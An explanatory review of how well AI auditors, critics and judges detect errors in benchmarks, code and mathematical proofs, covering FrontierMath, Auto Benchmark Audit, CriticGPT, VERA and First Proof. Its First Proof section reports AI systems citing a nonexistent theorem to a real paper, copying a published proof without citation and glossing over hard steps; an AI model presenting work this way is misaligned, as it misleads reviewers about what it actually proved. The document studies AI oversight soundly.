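In its announcements, Epoch AI doesn't name the model that did the flagging or say what share of the flags people confirmed, so readers can't work out the auditor's precision. Epoch AI could have said that most flags were valid whether the precision was 95% or 60%.

The published figures also give a little information about recall. The flags in May covered about a third of the 350 problems, or about 117, but Epoch AI ended up changing or removing 147. Even if every flag in May was right, about 30 faulty problems must have been found later, so the first round caught at most about 80% of the total. Further AI checks or the human reviewers could have found the rest. Some of the later changes could also be minor corrections that wouldn't have counted as fatal errors in May.

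It would help to know whether people also reviewed the problems the AI didn't flag. If they didn't, 42% is a minimum, because any errors the auditor missed are still in the benchmark. Suppose 147 of the 350 problems have errors, and an auditor catches two-thirds of them, with 73% of its flags correct. People would then check about 134 problems instead of 350 and fix 98, but 49 would still have errors. That is roughly one problem in seven, twice the error rate originally estimated for the whole benchmark.

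Soon after the release of version 2, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. Its answers matched most of the new keys, which provides some reassurance that the keys are correct. The match is good evidence only if people derived the keys without seeing a model's answers. The experts behind HLE-Verified did see model answers when they checked that benchmark.

*Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* describes a newer Epoch AI benchmark that has no answer key. Solutions to its 68 problems must be proofs in Lean, a language that lets a program check them. The problem statements must also be in Lean, and Epoch AI warns that the 18 translated by an AI may contain errors.

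### How Auto Benchmark Audit works

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) reports the measurements that are missing for FrontierMath. Its system, Auto Benchmark Audit (ABA), covers both ordinary question sets and tasks in which a model has to write code or operate a computer.

Auto Benchmark Audit starts with a benchmark's name and web address. One AI agent downloads the files and sorts them into a standard list for each task, covering its instructions, reference solution, tests and any software it needs. A second agent, the auditor, opens these files and uses a written rubric to look for problems. It can run commands, so it can check a program by running it as well as by reading it. In the main audit, the auditor was Claude Opus 4.7, and it was given the same rubric and instructions for every benchmark.

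The auditor has two modes. In static mode, it sees only the task and how the benchmark grades it. In trajectory mode, it also reads records of other models' attempts and the test results, which can expose faults that appear only when the software runs.

For each problem it finds, the auditor cites the files that show it, explains why it matters and suggests a fix. It also assigns the problem to one of three categories. In an instruction problem, the task might ask the model to sort records without specifying the order, even though the test accepts only one. In an environment problem, the task might require a program that isn't installed. Evaluation problems include wrong answer keys, which are benchmark errors, and tests that reject correct work, which cause grader errors. A major problem makes the task unsolvable as written, while someone with enough expertise could work around a minor one.

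In static mode, the auditor flagged major problems in 25.7% of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The share was 13% in mathematics, 14% in coding and about 42% in both medicine and safety. In mathematics, about two-thirds of the major problems were in the instructions. Wrong answer keys may be underrepresented there, because an auditor can spot an ambiguous question by reading it but may have to solve a question to find that its key is wrong.

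### Comparing the flags with known errors

Terminal-Bench 2 is a set of tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer. Each task received an average of three hours of human review, according to Gabor's *Every Benchmark is Broken*, but the maintainers later proposed fixes to 22 tasks. Wang and colleagues set aside four tasks with simple fixes and divided the problems in the rest into 21 issues. They compared these with what ABA had found without access to the fixes.

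They made the same kind of comparison for two scientific benchmarks, BixBench and ScienceAgentBench, using lists of known issues from the team behind BenchGuard, another AI auditor, so the two systems could be compared directly. All results in the table use Claude Opus 4.6. The first figure in each pair counts only full matches, and the second also counts partial ones.

| Benchmark | Auditor | Known issues | Recall | Precision |
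|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2 | ABA | 21 | 67% / 81% | 58% / 71% |
| BixBench | ABA | 24 | 63% / 79% | 50% / 71% |
| BixBench | BenchGuard | 24 | 54% / 79% | 39% / 68% |
| ScienceAgentBench | ABA | 12 | 83% / 92% | 41% / 52% |
| ScienceAgentBench | BenchGuard | 12 | 83% / 92% | not given / 58% |

ABA fully matched 14 of the 21 issues in Terminal-Bench 2. With so few issues, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 83%, and the differences between the two auditors are too small to say which is better.

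The precision figures are lower bounds because the lists of known errors are incomplete, and adding the missing errors can raise precision but not lower it. ABA reported 24 problems in the tasks that the maintainers had fixed, and 14 fully matched the maintainers' list. The other ten count as false alarms, but some could be real errors that the maintainers overlooked. If four were real, precision would be 75% instead of 58%.

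That argument applies only to the 24 findings. ABA also flagged 11 tasks that the maintainers had not fixed. The 24 can't include the findings on those tasks, because Wang and colleagues reviewed 11 findings on seven of them, and only ten of the 24 didn't match the maintainers' list. The comparison with that list therefore leaves out false alarms on tasks that nobody thought were broken. Wang and colleagues judged eight of the 11 findings they reviewed fully correct, and counting all 11 with the 24 gives a precision of 63%.

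An auditor's recall on all the errors may well be lower than its recall on an incomplete list of them, because the list contains only errors that people have already found, which are probably easier to notice than the rest.

### Reviewing the flags by hand

Wang and colleagues also had experts review samples of the flags. In static mode, across 12 well-known benchmarks, the experts fully confirmed 73% of 56 major findings and at least partly confirmed 91%. For 30 minor findings, the figures were 63% and 83%. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks, the auditor used trajectory mode, and the experts fully confirmed 92% of 25 major findings and at least partly confirmed 96%. Access to actual attempts may have helped, but precision also rises when a benchmark has more errors to find, and SWE-bench Verified has many.

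These figures allow a rough correction to the headline result. If 73% of the flagged tasks have a major problem, the share falls from 25.7% to about 19%. If the auditor also catches only two-thirds of such tasks, the true share is about 28%. The false alarms and missed errors nearly cancel out, so the overall rate could be about right even though many individual flags are wrong. However, the precision and recall figures come from different benchmarks and modes, and the estimate may be far off for any one field.

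On average, static mode marked as major only 53% of the items that trajectory mode did. Wang and colleagues take this overlap as support for static mode, but it also means that an auditor that only reads the task misses nearly half of what the same system flags as major when it can see attempts. Since 160 of the 168 benchmarks had no trajectory audit, they may contain many more errors that static mode missed.

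Removing the flagged tasks raised average performance by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. Scores would rise if the flags were right, but also if the auditor tended to flag hard tasks. Wang and colleagues tested whether failed attempts explained the additional flags in trajectory mode and report that they don't. The experts' reviews are still much better evidence that the flags are right than the higher scores are.

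### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, itself a cleaned-up version of an older benchmark. According to Epoch AI's page on it, OpenAI had audited 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full set of 500. The rate is much higher among the audited tasks because OpenAI looked where faulty tests were most likely.

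OpenAI gave two of the tasks as examples, and ABA had flagged both as major problems. Wang and colleagues say the auditor hadn't read OpenAI's post or searched the web, but people had discussed this benchmark online for years, so the model's training data may have included some criticism of it. Two examples are also too few to tell us much about recall.

### When models also review the flags

People confirmed the flags in all of these cases. In medicine, *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) used models for both the flagging and the review. It tested twelve models on 3,076 exam-style questions and found 107 that every model got wrong. On 94 of these, at least eight models chose the same wrong answer.

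The auditor, Claude Opus 5.5, received these 107 questions, another 445 on which the four leading models disagreed, and 60 that all twelve models had solved. It saw the question, the choices and the key, but not the other models' answers or the group each question came from. It chose its own answer before rating the key. A second AI reviewer, instructed to defend the published key, then examined every flag.

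| Questions | Number | First flags | Flags kept | Key judged wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading models disagreed | 445 | 68 | 60 | 4 |
| All twelve models failed | 107 | 68 | 65 | 18 |
| All twelve models solved | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second reviewer upheld 125 of the 136 flags, or 92%. In most of these cases, the objection was that the question was ambiguous or had another equally defensible answer. The two reviewers judged only 22 keys plainly wrong and three outdated.

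The 60 solved questions are meant to show that the auditor doesn't raise false alarms, but they are an easy test. Twelve models' answers had already matched the key on each question, so another model's answer was likely to match too. False alarms are most likely when the key is right and models make the same mistake. To measure those, Nananukul and Kejriwal would need questions that models get wrong but whose keys clinicians have confirmed.

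Among the 94 questions on which most models chose the same answer, 59 flags were upheld. In 45 of these, the second reviewer chose that answer too. Either the key is wrong or the reviewer shares the other models' blind spot, which its instruction to defend the key can't remove.

Some flags are easy to believe. A reader needs no medical training to see that one dental question has choices so full of typing errors that they hardly make sense. Another question, about a study of stroke patients, asks whether a scale called the Barthel index is an adequate measure of outcome on its own. The key's answer is yes, but all twelve models answered no. To decide whether the key is wrong, someone has to read the study's abstract and judge which answer it supports.

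Nananukul and Kejriwal accept these limits, describing the unsolved questions as needing review, not as confirmed errors. They have released the flagged questions for clinicians to check. Removing all 125 questions raised every model's score by two to three points and barely changed the models' ranking.

### Solving a flawed problem and auditing one

*SOOHAK* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a mathematics benchmark, gives another reason for caution. It includes 99 flawed problems, each of which contradicts itself, leaves out an assumption or has no unique answer. Son and colleagues took these problems from submissions they had rejected during quality control, so the flaws are much like the errors an auditor would meet in practice. The Decoder's *New math benchmark reveals AI models confidently solve problems* instead describes the flaws as intentional.

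A model got credit only if it identified the flaw instead of confidently giving a number. The table shows some of the results, from three attempts at each problem. The first column of figures is for a separate set of 340 sound, research-level problems.

| Model | Sound problems solved (mean@3) | Flaws identified (mean@3) | Flaws identified at least once (pass@3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 9.6% | 49.5% | 73.7% |
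| GPT-OSS-120B | 11.3% | 43.8% | 60.6% |
| GPT-5 | 26.4% | 43.1% | 61.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 30.4% | 41.4% | 50.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10.4% | 26.6% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.0% | 2.7% | 5.1% |

Each of the 11 models identified the flaws in fewer than half of its attempts. Larger models and longer reasoning improved results on the sound problems, but Son and colleagues saw no similar pattern for the flawed ones. All 11 predate the models that audited the medical questions, so newer models may do better.

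GLM-5 was the best at identifying flaws but one of the worst at solving the sound problems. These results can be consistent, because a model that objected to every problem would score 100% on the flawed set. Testing on flawed problems alone measures recall but not false alarms.

ABA's recall of 67% on Terminal-Bench 2 looks much better than these scores. Part of the difference may come from the task. A model solving a problem has reason to assume that an answer exists, and it may fill in a missing assumption with the usual one without saying so. An auditor is told to look for faults. It also has the answer key, and often a reference solution or tests, so it can find disagreements between these materials even if it wouldn't have flagged the question alone.

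The existing results can't show how much this matters, because the tasks and the models differ. A direct test would give one model SOOHAK's flawed problems mixed with sound ones of similar difficulty. The model would try to solve them in one run and audit them in another, with the answer keys hidden in half of the audits. Counting its objections to the sound problems would also show whether the auditor finds more flaws or just raises more objections.

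A model can help find bad answer keys without recognising or objecting to a flaw, because its answer may prompt a person to look again. SOOHAK's human reviewers compared models' solutions with the contributors' own and asked the contributors about any disagreements. Son and colleagues corrected 87 items through this review process.

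## CriticGPT: AI critics tested on deliberately planted errors

Epoch AI could count the errors that its AI auditor flagged in FrontierMath, but not the ones it missed, because nobody had a full list. One way to estimate how many errors a checker misses is to plant some. If a tester inserts 100 mistakes and the checker finds 60, its recall on those mistakes is 60%. If it also finds 30 natural mistakes, the work probably contained about 30 / 0.6 = 50. This estimate assumes that natural mistakes are as easy to find as planted ones, which is often doubtful. Planting errors also doesn't measure precision, since someone still has to read the checker's other reports and decide which are real.

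OpenAI used planted errors to train and test CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that reviews code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues describe it in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). They wanted to help the contractors whose ratings OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, because raters who miss a bug will reward the model for writing it.

CriticGPT reads a question and an answer, quotes parts of the answer and comments on each. In one example, ChatGPT was asked to write a function that opens files only inside a folder called "/safedir". Its code checked only that the file's full path began with those characters. CriticGPT pointed out that a folder with a similar name, such as "/safedir2", would also pass. But in the same critique, it exaggerated how serious other issues in the code were.

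### How contractors planted the bugs

Contractors edited ChatGPT's Python answers to add subtle bugs, and described each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. OpenAI asked them to confirm that an AI critic missed each bug at least once in three attempts. The team didn't strictly enforce this rule, but it made the bugs noticeably harder for both the researchers and the models to find.

The same contractor then compared four critiques of the altered code, three by models and one consisting of the contractor's own bug descriptions. They rated each critique overall and on whether it mentioned the planted bug, missed any severe problem, or contained trivial complaints or invented problems. Having a known bug made these ratings more consistent. On ordinary code that ChatGPT had written badly, contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better.

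The team trained a reward model to predict the overall ratings, then trained the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse in automated tests, on both natural and planted bugs.

### Thoroughness and invented problems

A critique with more comments is more likely to mention the real bug, but also more likely to include an invented one. McAleese and colleagues added a search procedure to control this trade-off. It makes the critic start a comment by quoting some of the code, and samples four ways to continue. It keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, makes the critic add another comment to each, and again samples four continuations of both. After four rounds there are 4 + 3 × 8 = 28 critiques, and the procedure picks the one with the highest value of

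*r* + *λh*

where *r* is the reward model's score, *h* is the number of quoted passages with comments, and *λ* is a number that the user chooses. Suppose one critique has two comments and a score of 1.0, and another has five comments and a score of 0.4. The short one wins if *λ* is below 0.2 and the long one wins if it is above. A user can therefore make the critic more thorough or more cautious without retraining it. McAleese and colleagues say they don't know which setting would produce the best training data.

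### What people and critics caught

Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT with a suitable prompt caught many more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and took a median of about 50 minutes per review. McAleese and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to shorter reviews, then to unfamiliarity with particular Python libraries and the difficulty of the bugs. They estimate that a larger ChatGPT without the special training would need about 30 times as much computing power for its initial training to match CriticGPT's catch rate.

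The natural bugs came from answers that an earlier rater had marked down for a clear fault. Contractors preferred model critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on planted bugs, but preferred CriticGPT's only 63% of the time on natural ones. One would expect a smaller advantage on natural bugs, since a person had already caught every one in the set. The set leaves out bugs that no rater noticed, where a critic would be most useful.

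The team also gave contractors CriticGPT's comments as a first draft for their own reviews. Contractors often deleted comments but added them less often. Their reviews were more thorough than those of people working alone, and about as thorough as CriticGPT's. They contained fewer invented problems and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's reviews, but more than those of unaided people. The contractors mostly did meta-verification, removing bad flags, and added little to recall.

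Another test used answers from ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had called "flawless", most of them not about code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of these cases found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second raters gave only 6% of "flawless" answers such a low rating. The critiques evidently helped people find real faults, although some people may have lowered their ratings because a critique was persuasive rather than correct. By this fairly strict standard, about three in four reports were not worth acting on, which is unsurprising when most of the answers are good.

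The team had less success with competition programming, where test cases show which solution is right. Contractors saw one correct and one incorrect solution to the same problem and had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running the code. CriticGPT's predecessor, a critic of GPT-4's size without the search procedure, gave no significant help. The problems were so hard that ChatGPT needed many attempts to solve them, and the critic couldn't spot the bugs in the failed attempts.

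### Do planted errors predict natural ones?

McAleese and colleagues found that CriticGPT without the search procedure learned to ignore kinds of error that were rare among the planted bugs. On natural bugs, its critiques could be less thorough than those of ordinary ChatGPT, which had more training. On both planted and natural bugs, CriticGPT beat a version of ChatGPT with about as much training as it had. So practice on planted bugs helped with natural ones, but less than the scores on planted bugs suggested.

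*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) goes beyond code, collecting solutions in medicine, science, mathematics, programming, law and the invented language Lojban, with experts' notes on the errors in the flawed ones. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, on these solutions.

The table gives the best result by any model. The F1 score combines the share of accepted solutions that are correct with the share of correct solutions that are accepted. The next column shows the score a checker would get by accepting every solution, and the last shows how often the model identified the same error as the expert.

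| Subject | Source of the errors | Best F1 | F1 from accepting everything | Error identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | GPT-4's own wrong answers | 0.94 | 0.44 | 80% |
| Graduate-level science | Planted by GPT-4, mostly revised by experts | 0.80 | 0.67 | 69% |
| University mathematics | Planted by GPT-4, then reviewed | 0.87 | 0.67 | 87% |
| Surgery (single sentences) | Models told to argue for a given answer | 0.94 | 0.81 | 82% |

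The best results on natural errors, in the first row, are better than those on the planted science errors. But the two sets of errors also differ in subject, so the table can't show whether planted errors are harder to find. The medical questions are also public, and a model that has memorized the published answer can reject a wrong one without finding the faulty step. In science, even when o3 was given the correct solution next to the flawed one, its choice of the first error matched the expert's only 79% of the time, so some apparent misses are probably disagreements about where the error starts.

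The medical results also show that people can be poor checkers. A clinician who read GPT-4's answers, with access to the internet but not the answer key, accepted 92% of the correct answers and 56% of the wrong ones. The questions were unusually hard, and Recchia and colleagues had already excluded 97 of the 319 because neither of two clinicians agreed with the key.

Planted errors usually change the final answer, so a checker can catch them by solving the problem itself and comparing answers, without examining any steps. The programming data include a harder test, in which GPT-4 correctly says whether a program works but gives bad reasons. The best model identified the fault in only 40% of these arguments, compared with 77% of those that reached the wrong verdict. Human programmers also found the correct-verdict arguments harder, identifying the fault in 26% of them, compared with 60% of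 the others. A checker that does well on planted errors may therefore miss many cases where bad reasoning leads to a right answer.

### Missing steps are harder to notice

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) planted errors in models' explanations of moral judgments about pictured scenes by removing a necessary step, inserting a contradiction, or adding an invented detail. Each of 800 online workers read one explanation and said whether it contained a factual or logical error. The workers flagged 39% of the explanations with a missing step, 69% of those with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail. They also flagged 16% of the sound explanations, so some of the correct flags were probably guesses.

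Vision-language models given the same task also had the most trouble with missing steps. Park and colleagues found that these were the most common natural error in explanations by six such models. A test with planted errors can therefore be misleading if its mix of errors differs from the natural one, even if each planted error is realistic. With equal numbers of the three kinds, the workers' average recall is 58%. If 70% of natural errors were missing steps and the rest were evenly split, their average recall would be 48%.

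### VERA's automatically planted errors

VERA, a system for checking how models reason about security bugs, lets researchers plant errors with almost no effort. In *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026) had models fill in a structured record instead of writing free text. The record lists the program's relevant variables and operations, how the state of each piece of memory changes, and the verdict. A program can then plant an error by deleting a step or reversing the verdict, so the exact error is known. VERA checks most of the record with fixed rules and uses a language model for the parts that require interpretation.

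The table shows some results for "use-after-free" bugs, in which a program uses memory it has already released. Three language models checked the same records for comparison. The first figure in each pair is recall, and the second is the share of records with some other planted error that the check wrongly flagged.

| Planted error | VERA's rules | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
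| Wrong list of variables or operations | 53% / 0% | 62% / 13% | 69% / 30% | 98% / 1% |
| Step added or removed | 59% / 0% | 16% / 2% | 73% / 35% | 100% / 0% |
| Steps in the wrong order | 100% / 1% | 0% / 9% | 62% / 26% | 100% / 0% |
| Evidence from code that never runs | 91% / 0% | 35% / 0% | 22% / 1% | 100% / 22% |
| Verdict contradicts the record | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 75% / 9% | 100% / 19% |

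Hu and colleagues conclude that VERA matches or outperforms the AI judges on every check that relies mainly on rules. Their figures don't support this for the first two rows, where Mistral Large did much better than VERA with almost no false alarms. The judges differ so much that one judge's result is weak evidence about AI judges in general. All three are also older than the best current models.

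Hu and colleagues checked whether the planted errors were realistic by having the three judges describe any errors they saw in 3,000 unaltered records. Nearly all of the 41,365 reported errors fitted one of VERA's 13 kinds of planted error. The list therefore covers the kinds of error AI judges notice, but those judges may overlook other kinds.

The frequencies of planted and natural errors don't match either. One of VERA's checks, which had perfect recall, looks for steps that refer to an execution path the record never declared. Undeclared paths account for only about 9% of the natural path errors the judges reported, and almost all the rest are vaguely stated conditions. Hu and colleagues planted vague conditions too, but the check they describe wouldn't detect them.

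The low false-alarm rates also need careful reading, because the scoring left out anything a check had already flagged in the record before the change. A rule that wrongly flags many natural records could still have a rate near zero. On natural records, VERA reported errors about as often when the model's verdict was right as when it was wrong. Hu and colleagues take this to mean that models are often right for the wrong reasons. Many of the flags may instead be about poor record-keeping, which has little effect on the verdict. People would have to read a sample of the flags to find out.

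### Two checkers that miss the same errors

Two checkers that each miss 10% of errors will together miss 1% only if the second misses 10% of the errors that the first missed. Out of 100 errors, the first checker misses 10. If the second catches nine of those, one remains. If those ten are unusually hard and the second catches only half, five remain. If both checkers miss the same errors, all ten remain.

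In general, if each misses a share *p* of the errors and their misses have correlation *ρ*, the share that both miss is *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*). For *p* = 10%:

| Correlation between misses | Errors that both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 10% |

Adding more checkers may not help. Suppose that every available model misses the same 8 of the 100 errors, and that each independently misses about 2 of the other 92. One model then misses about 10%, two together miss just over 8%, and 20 together still miss 8%.

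Models learn from much of the same text, so they can acquire the same blind spots. In the medical audit described earlier, most of the models often agreed on an answer that the key marked wrong, although the key itself may have been mistaken. Hu and colleagues found a similar pattern when six models examined 1,468 functions for bugs. All six reported a bug in 103 functions that were labelled safe, and all six missed 37 real bugs.

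Roughly half of those functions were safe versions. If the models made mistakes independently, they would have to flag at least 72% of safe functions on average to produce 103 unanimous false alarms among about 734 safe functions. If each model flagged half of them, independent mistakes would produce only about 11. Some of the 103 may contain a bug that the labellers missed, but shared mistakes are a more likely explanation for most of them. The models often made the same mistakes on a function before and after its bug was fixed, which suggests they were reacting to how the code looked.

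Changing the method of checking can help even when the models are closely related. McAleese and colleagues trained GPT-4-family classifiers to detect tampered code. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, the critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. A second checker's recall on errors the first one missed is a better measure of what it adds than its overall recall, which could be much higher.

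### How a wrong draft influences the checker

A checker can also adopt a mistake from the work it is reading. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave 11 models problems with one or two incorrect solutions and told them to verify each solution before writing their own. They chose problems that three of the open models solved only some of the time. The table combines the results for 60 competition mathematics problems, with 16 attempts at each.

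| Model | Correct with no draft | Correct with one wrong draft |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 83% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60% | 47% |
| Qwen3-32B | 51% | 36% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51% | 18% |

The strongest models got only slightly worse, but these problems were already easy for them. A harder set might affect them more. Cheng and colleagues didn't test them on the other kinds of task, where the open models also got worse.

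Even when told that the draft was wrong, the open models still did worse in most tests than with no draft. Cheng and colleagues looked for the reason in the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. Each answer can be drawn as a tree of operations, so a program can count how many changes turn one answer into another. The models' answers were closer to a wrong draft when they had seen it than when they hadn't, even if the prompt labelled it wrong.

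When the models themselves correctly judged the draft to be wrong, Nvidia's Nemotron models recovered some or all of the lost accuracy, but GPT-OSS-20B remained much worse. A model can therefore pass a test of error detection and still make a similar error when it tries to correct the work.

The experiments measure how well models solve a problem after reading a bad solution, so they don't directly show how many errors a checker would miss. They matter most for a checker that works out its own answer and compares it with the solution under review. Such a checker should solve the problem before it sees that solution, or the two answers may agree only because the solution influenced it.

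Training can also reduce the effect. Cheng and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B to start over after finding an error in a draft. When the model was shown one wrong draft, its accuracy rose from 18% to 41% on one set of competition problems, but by only 2 to 7 points on three others. It also became worse at using correct drafts.

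## Mathematical proofs: expert referees, AI judges and formal checking

A grader with a reliable answer key can mark a final answer in seconds, but proofs have no such key. Most theorems have several valid proofs, so a referee who knows one still has to follow the argument on the page. One bad step is enough to invalidate the proof, and that step may be hard to see because the writer left it out or cited a paper that doesn't contain the result.

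Long proofs are even harder to check. Suppose a checker wrongly flags each correct step with a probability of 1%, independently of the other steps. It will reject about 40% of sound proofs with 50 steps. If it catches 80% of wrong steps, it will miss the error in one out of five proofs that contain a single error. It will still reject some of those proofs, but only because it wrongly flags a correct step.

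### AI judges on competition proofs

*Proof or Bluff* (2025) tested 11 reasoning models on writing full proofs for the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, one of the country's hardest school competitions. Such models had done impressively in competitions that ask only for a final answer, but they had serious trouble writing rigorous proofs.

Judging proofs was also difficult. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) cite a finding by Luong and colleagues that Gemini Deep Think, which reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, graded olympiad proofs with only 50% accuracy. That figure doesn't show whether the model was too generous or too harsh.

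Hard2Verify, Pandit and colleagues' set of expert-marked olympiad solutions, makes it possible to measure false acceptances and false rejections separately. On this set, GPT-4.1 accepted most of the wrong steps but rejected very few correct ones. Barkallah and colleagues later found that GPT-5.4 mini, a small but newer model, caught about 90% of the wrong steps when they pooled eight runs and counted a step as wrong if any run flagged it. Under this rule, extra runs can only add rejections, including rejections of correct steps. If each run independently flagged 1% of correct steps, eight runs together would flag nearly 8%.

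They also tested a way to reduce false alarms. A language model first rewrites the proof as small modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument. The model then checks one module at a time, assuming that the results the module relies on are correct. A last step determines which flagged problems are serious enough to matter.

In one olympiad solution, an early result showed that a set *S* can't contain both *d* and −*d*. A later lemma used this as if all the nonzero numbers in *S* had the same sign. That doesn't follow, since the set {1, −2} meets the first condition but not the second. The model caught the mistake after rewriting the proof with the earlier result written out next to the lemma. On Hard2Verify, this method found about as many errors as asking the model to judge the proof directly, and it flagged 28% fewer correct steps per proof. When rewriting, the model may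 change the argument and then check something the author never wrote. Barkallah and colleagues therefore had the model compare the two versions and fix any differences.

Research papers were much harder to check. The team collected 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later corrected a total of 109 errors. Even after eight runs, both methods missed about 40% of these known errors and reported several problems per paper that matched none of them. Some of these problems may be real errors that the authors didn't mention.

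### How First Proof's referees worked

First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, tests AI systems on research problems whose solutions people have found but not yet published. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of ten problems in June 2026. Each contributor supplied a proof of at most eight pages, which another expert refereed. The organisers also ran several leading models in short trials, and none solved any of the final ten problems. The refereed proofs help guard against flawed questions, which tend to accumulate when problems are filtered for those that models fail.

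The organisers tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, with a single prompt per problem, and three "harnesses", which are programs that call language models many times. The harnesses were ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus University), the Moonshot Harness (University of California, Los Angeles) and Momus (Princeton). Each system had 24 hours and no human help.

Thirty experts, three for each problem, graded the proofs at a two-day meeting at Harvard. They didn't know which system had written which proof, and at least two of them reported on each one. The possible grades were essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions, and rejection. An error counted as minor if the referees would trust a mathematician in the field to fix it without anyone reviewing the correction. The editors then combined the reports into one decision on each proof.

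| System | Flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost of running it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |
| All | 5 | 12 | 3 | 19 | $9,116 |

ProofCouncil has only nine results because server errors stopped it on one problem. Seventeen of the 39 proofs passed, meaning the referees asked for minor revisions at most. Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing proof.

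Thirty people working for two days comes to about a day and a half of expert time per proof, while ChatGPT 5.5 Pro produced its proofs for about $12 each. The refereeing was still fast for mathematics. Peer review of a typical proof takes half a year or more, according to Howlett (2026) in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*. The article also quotes Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, who calls grading AI solutions "kind of a painful, thankless task".

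### What passed and what was wrong

A request for minor revisions didn't always mean that the mathematics needed repair, because the organisers told referees to give any correct, comprehensible proof at least that rating, however badly it was written or referenced. On a problem about a variant of the paper Möbius band, three systems closely followed a published proof by the problem's author, Richard Schwartz. Two copied even the labels in his argument and never cited the paper. The referees passed all three because the mathematics was right, although a journal would probably have rejected such work immediately.

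ProofCouncil solved a problem about random processes differently from the human authors and proved a slightly stronger intermediate result. All three referees rated this proof essentially flawless. A grader who only compared it with the human proof might well have marked it wrong.

The rejected proofs often went wrong at the hardest point. Abouzaid and colleagues report that the systems wrote out routine steps in great detail but tended to skip the difficult ones, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments" or to papers that didn't contain the claimed result. In the most blatant case, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem essentially equivalent to the one it had to prove and attributed it to a real paper by the problem's author, which contains no such theorem. Another of its proofs relied on a lemma very close to an open conjecture.

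Some errors were subtler. In the problem about random processes, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a result as if it held everywhere, when it holds only "almost everywhere", meaning exceptions are possible but have probability zero. Those exceptions made the problem difficult. According to the referees' summary, a non-expert would have trouble isolating this error.

These patterns are a problem for a checker that gives equal attention to every step, because most of the steps in such a proof may be correct and the important failure may be a sentence that claims too much. Park and colleagues' experiments with planted errors also found that people and models had the most trouble noticing missing steps.

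The referees couldn't always agree on a rating. One proof about matroids, structures that generalise the idea of independent vectors, relied on a "fact" that isn't in the literature. The referees thought it was probably true but would take substantial work to prove. They spent a long time on the proof and debated whether to reject it or ask for major revisions, and the editors rejected it. That decision is reasonable, but an AI judge could disagree with an official rating like this one without having missed anything.

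### Comparing AI judges with the referees

The official grading used only human referees, so it produced no AI verdicts to compare with theirs. Barkallah and colleagues, who include one of First Proof's organisers, later used the referees' reports to test AI judges. They dropped one system's proofs because each contained many errors, and kept only proofs on which the referees agreed. This left 13 flawed proofs and three correct ones, with 24 separate errors in total.

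A direct AI judge, GPT-5.5, found 54% of the errors, and 76% of the errors it reported matched one from the referees. With the proofs divided into modules, it found 66%, only about three more errors, and 77% of its reports matched. Repeated checking raised the share of errors found to 71% with the modules but made almost no difference for the direct judge.

These figures measure whether the judge found the same errors as the referees, which is stricter than asking whether it reached the same verdict, since a judge could miss one of two errors in a proof and still reject it. Barkallah and colleagues don't report how many flawed proofs the judge would have accepted or how many correct ones it would have rejected. Three correct proofs would tell us little about false rejections anyway, because a judge that accepted all three could still have a false-rejection rate as high as 63%.

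The selection also removed many of the difficult cases. Among the proofs by ProofCouncil, the Moonshot Harness and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, 13 were rejected or sent back for major revisions. This matches the number of flawed proofs in the comparison, so the dropped system was almost certainly Momus. If so, the comparison leaves out all 11 proofs by the other three systems that needed minor revisions. A judge deciding whether a proof passes would need to handle those too.

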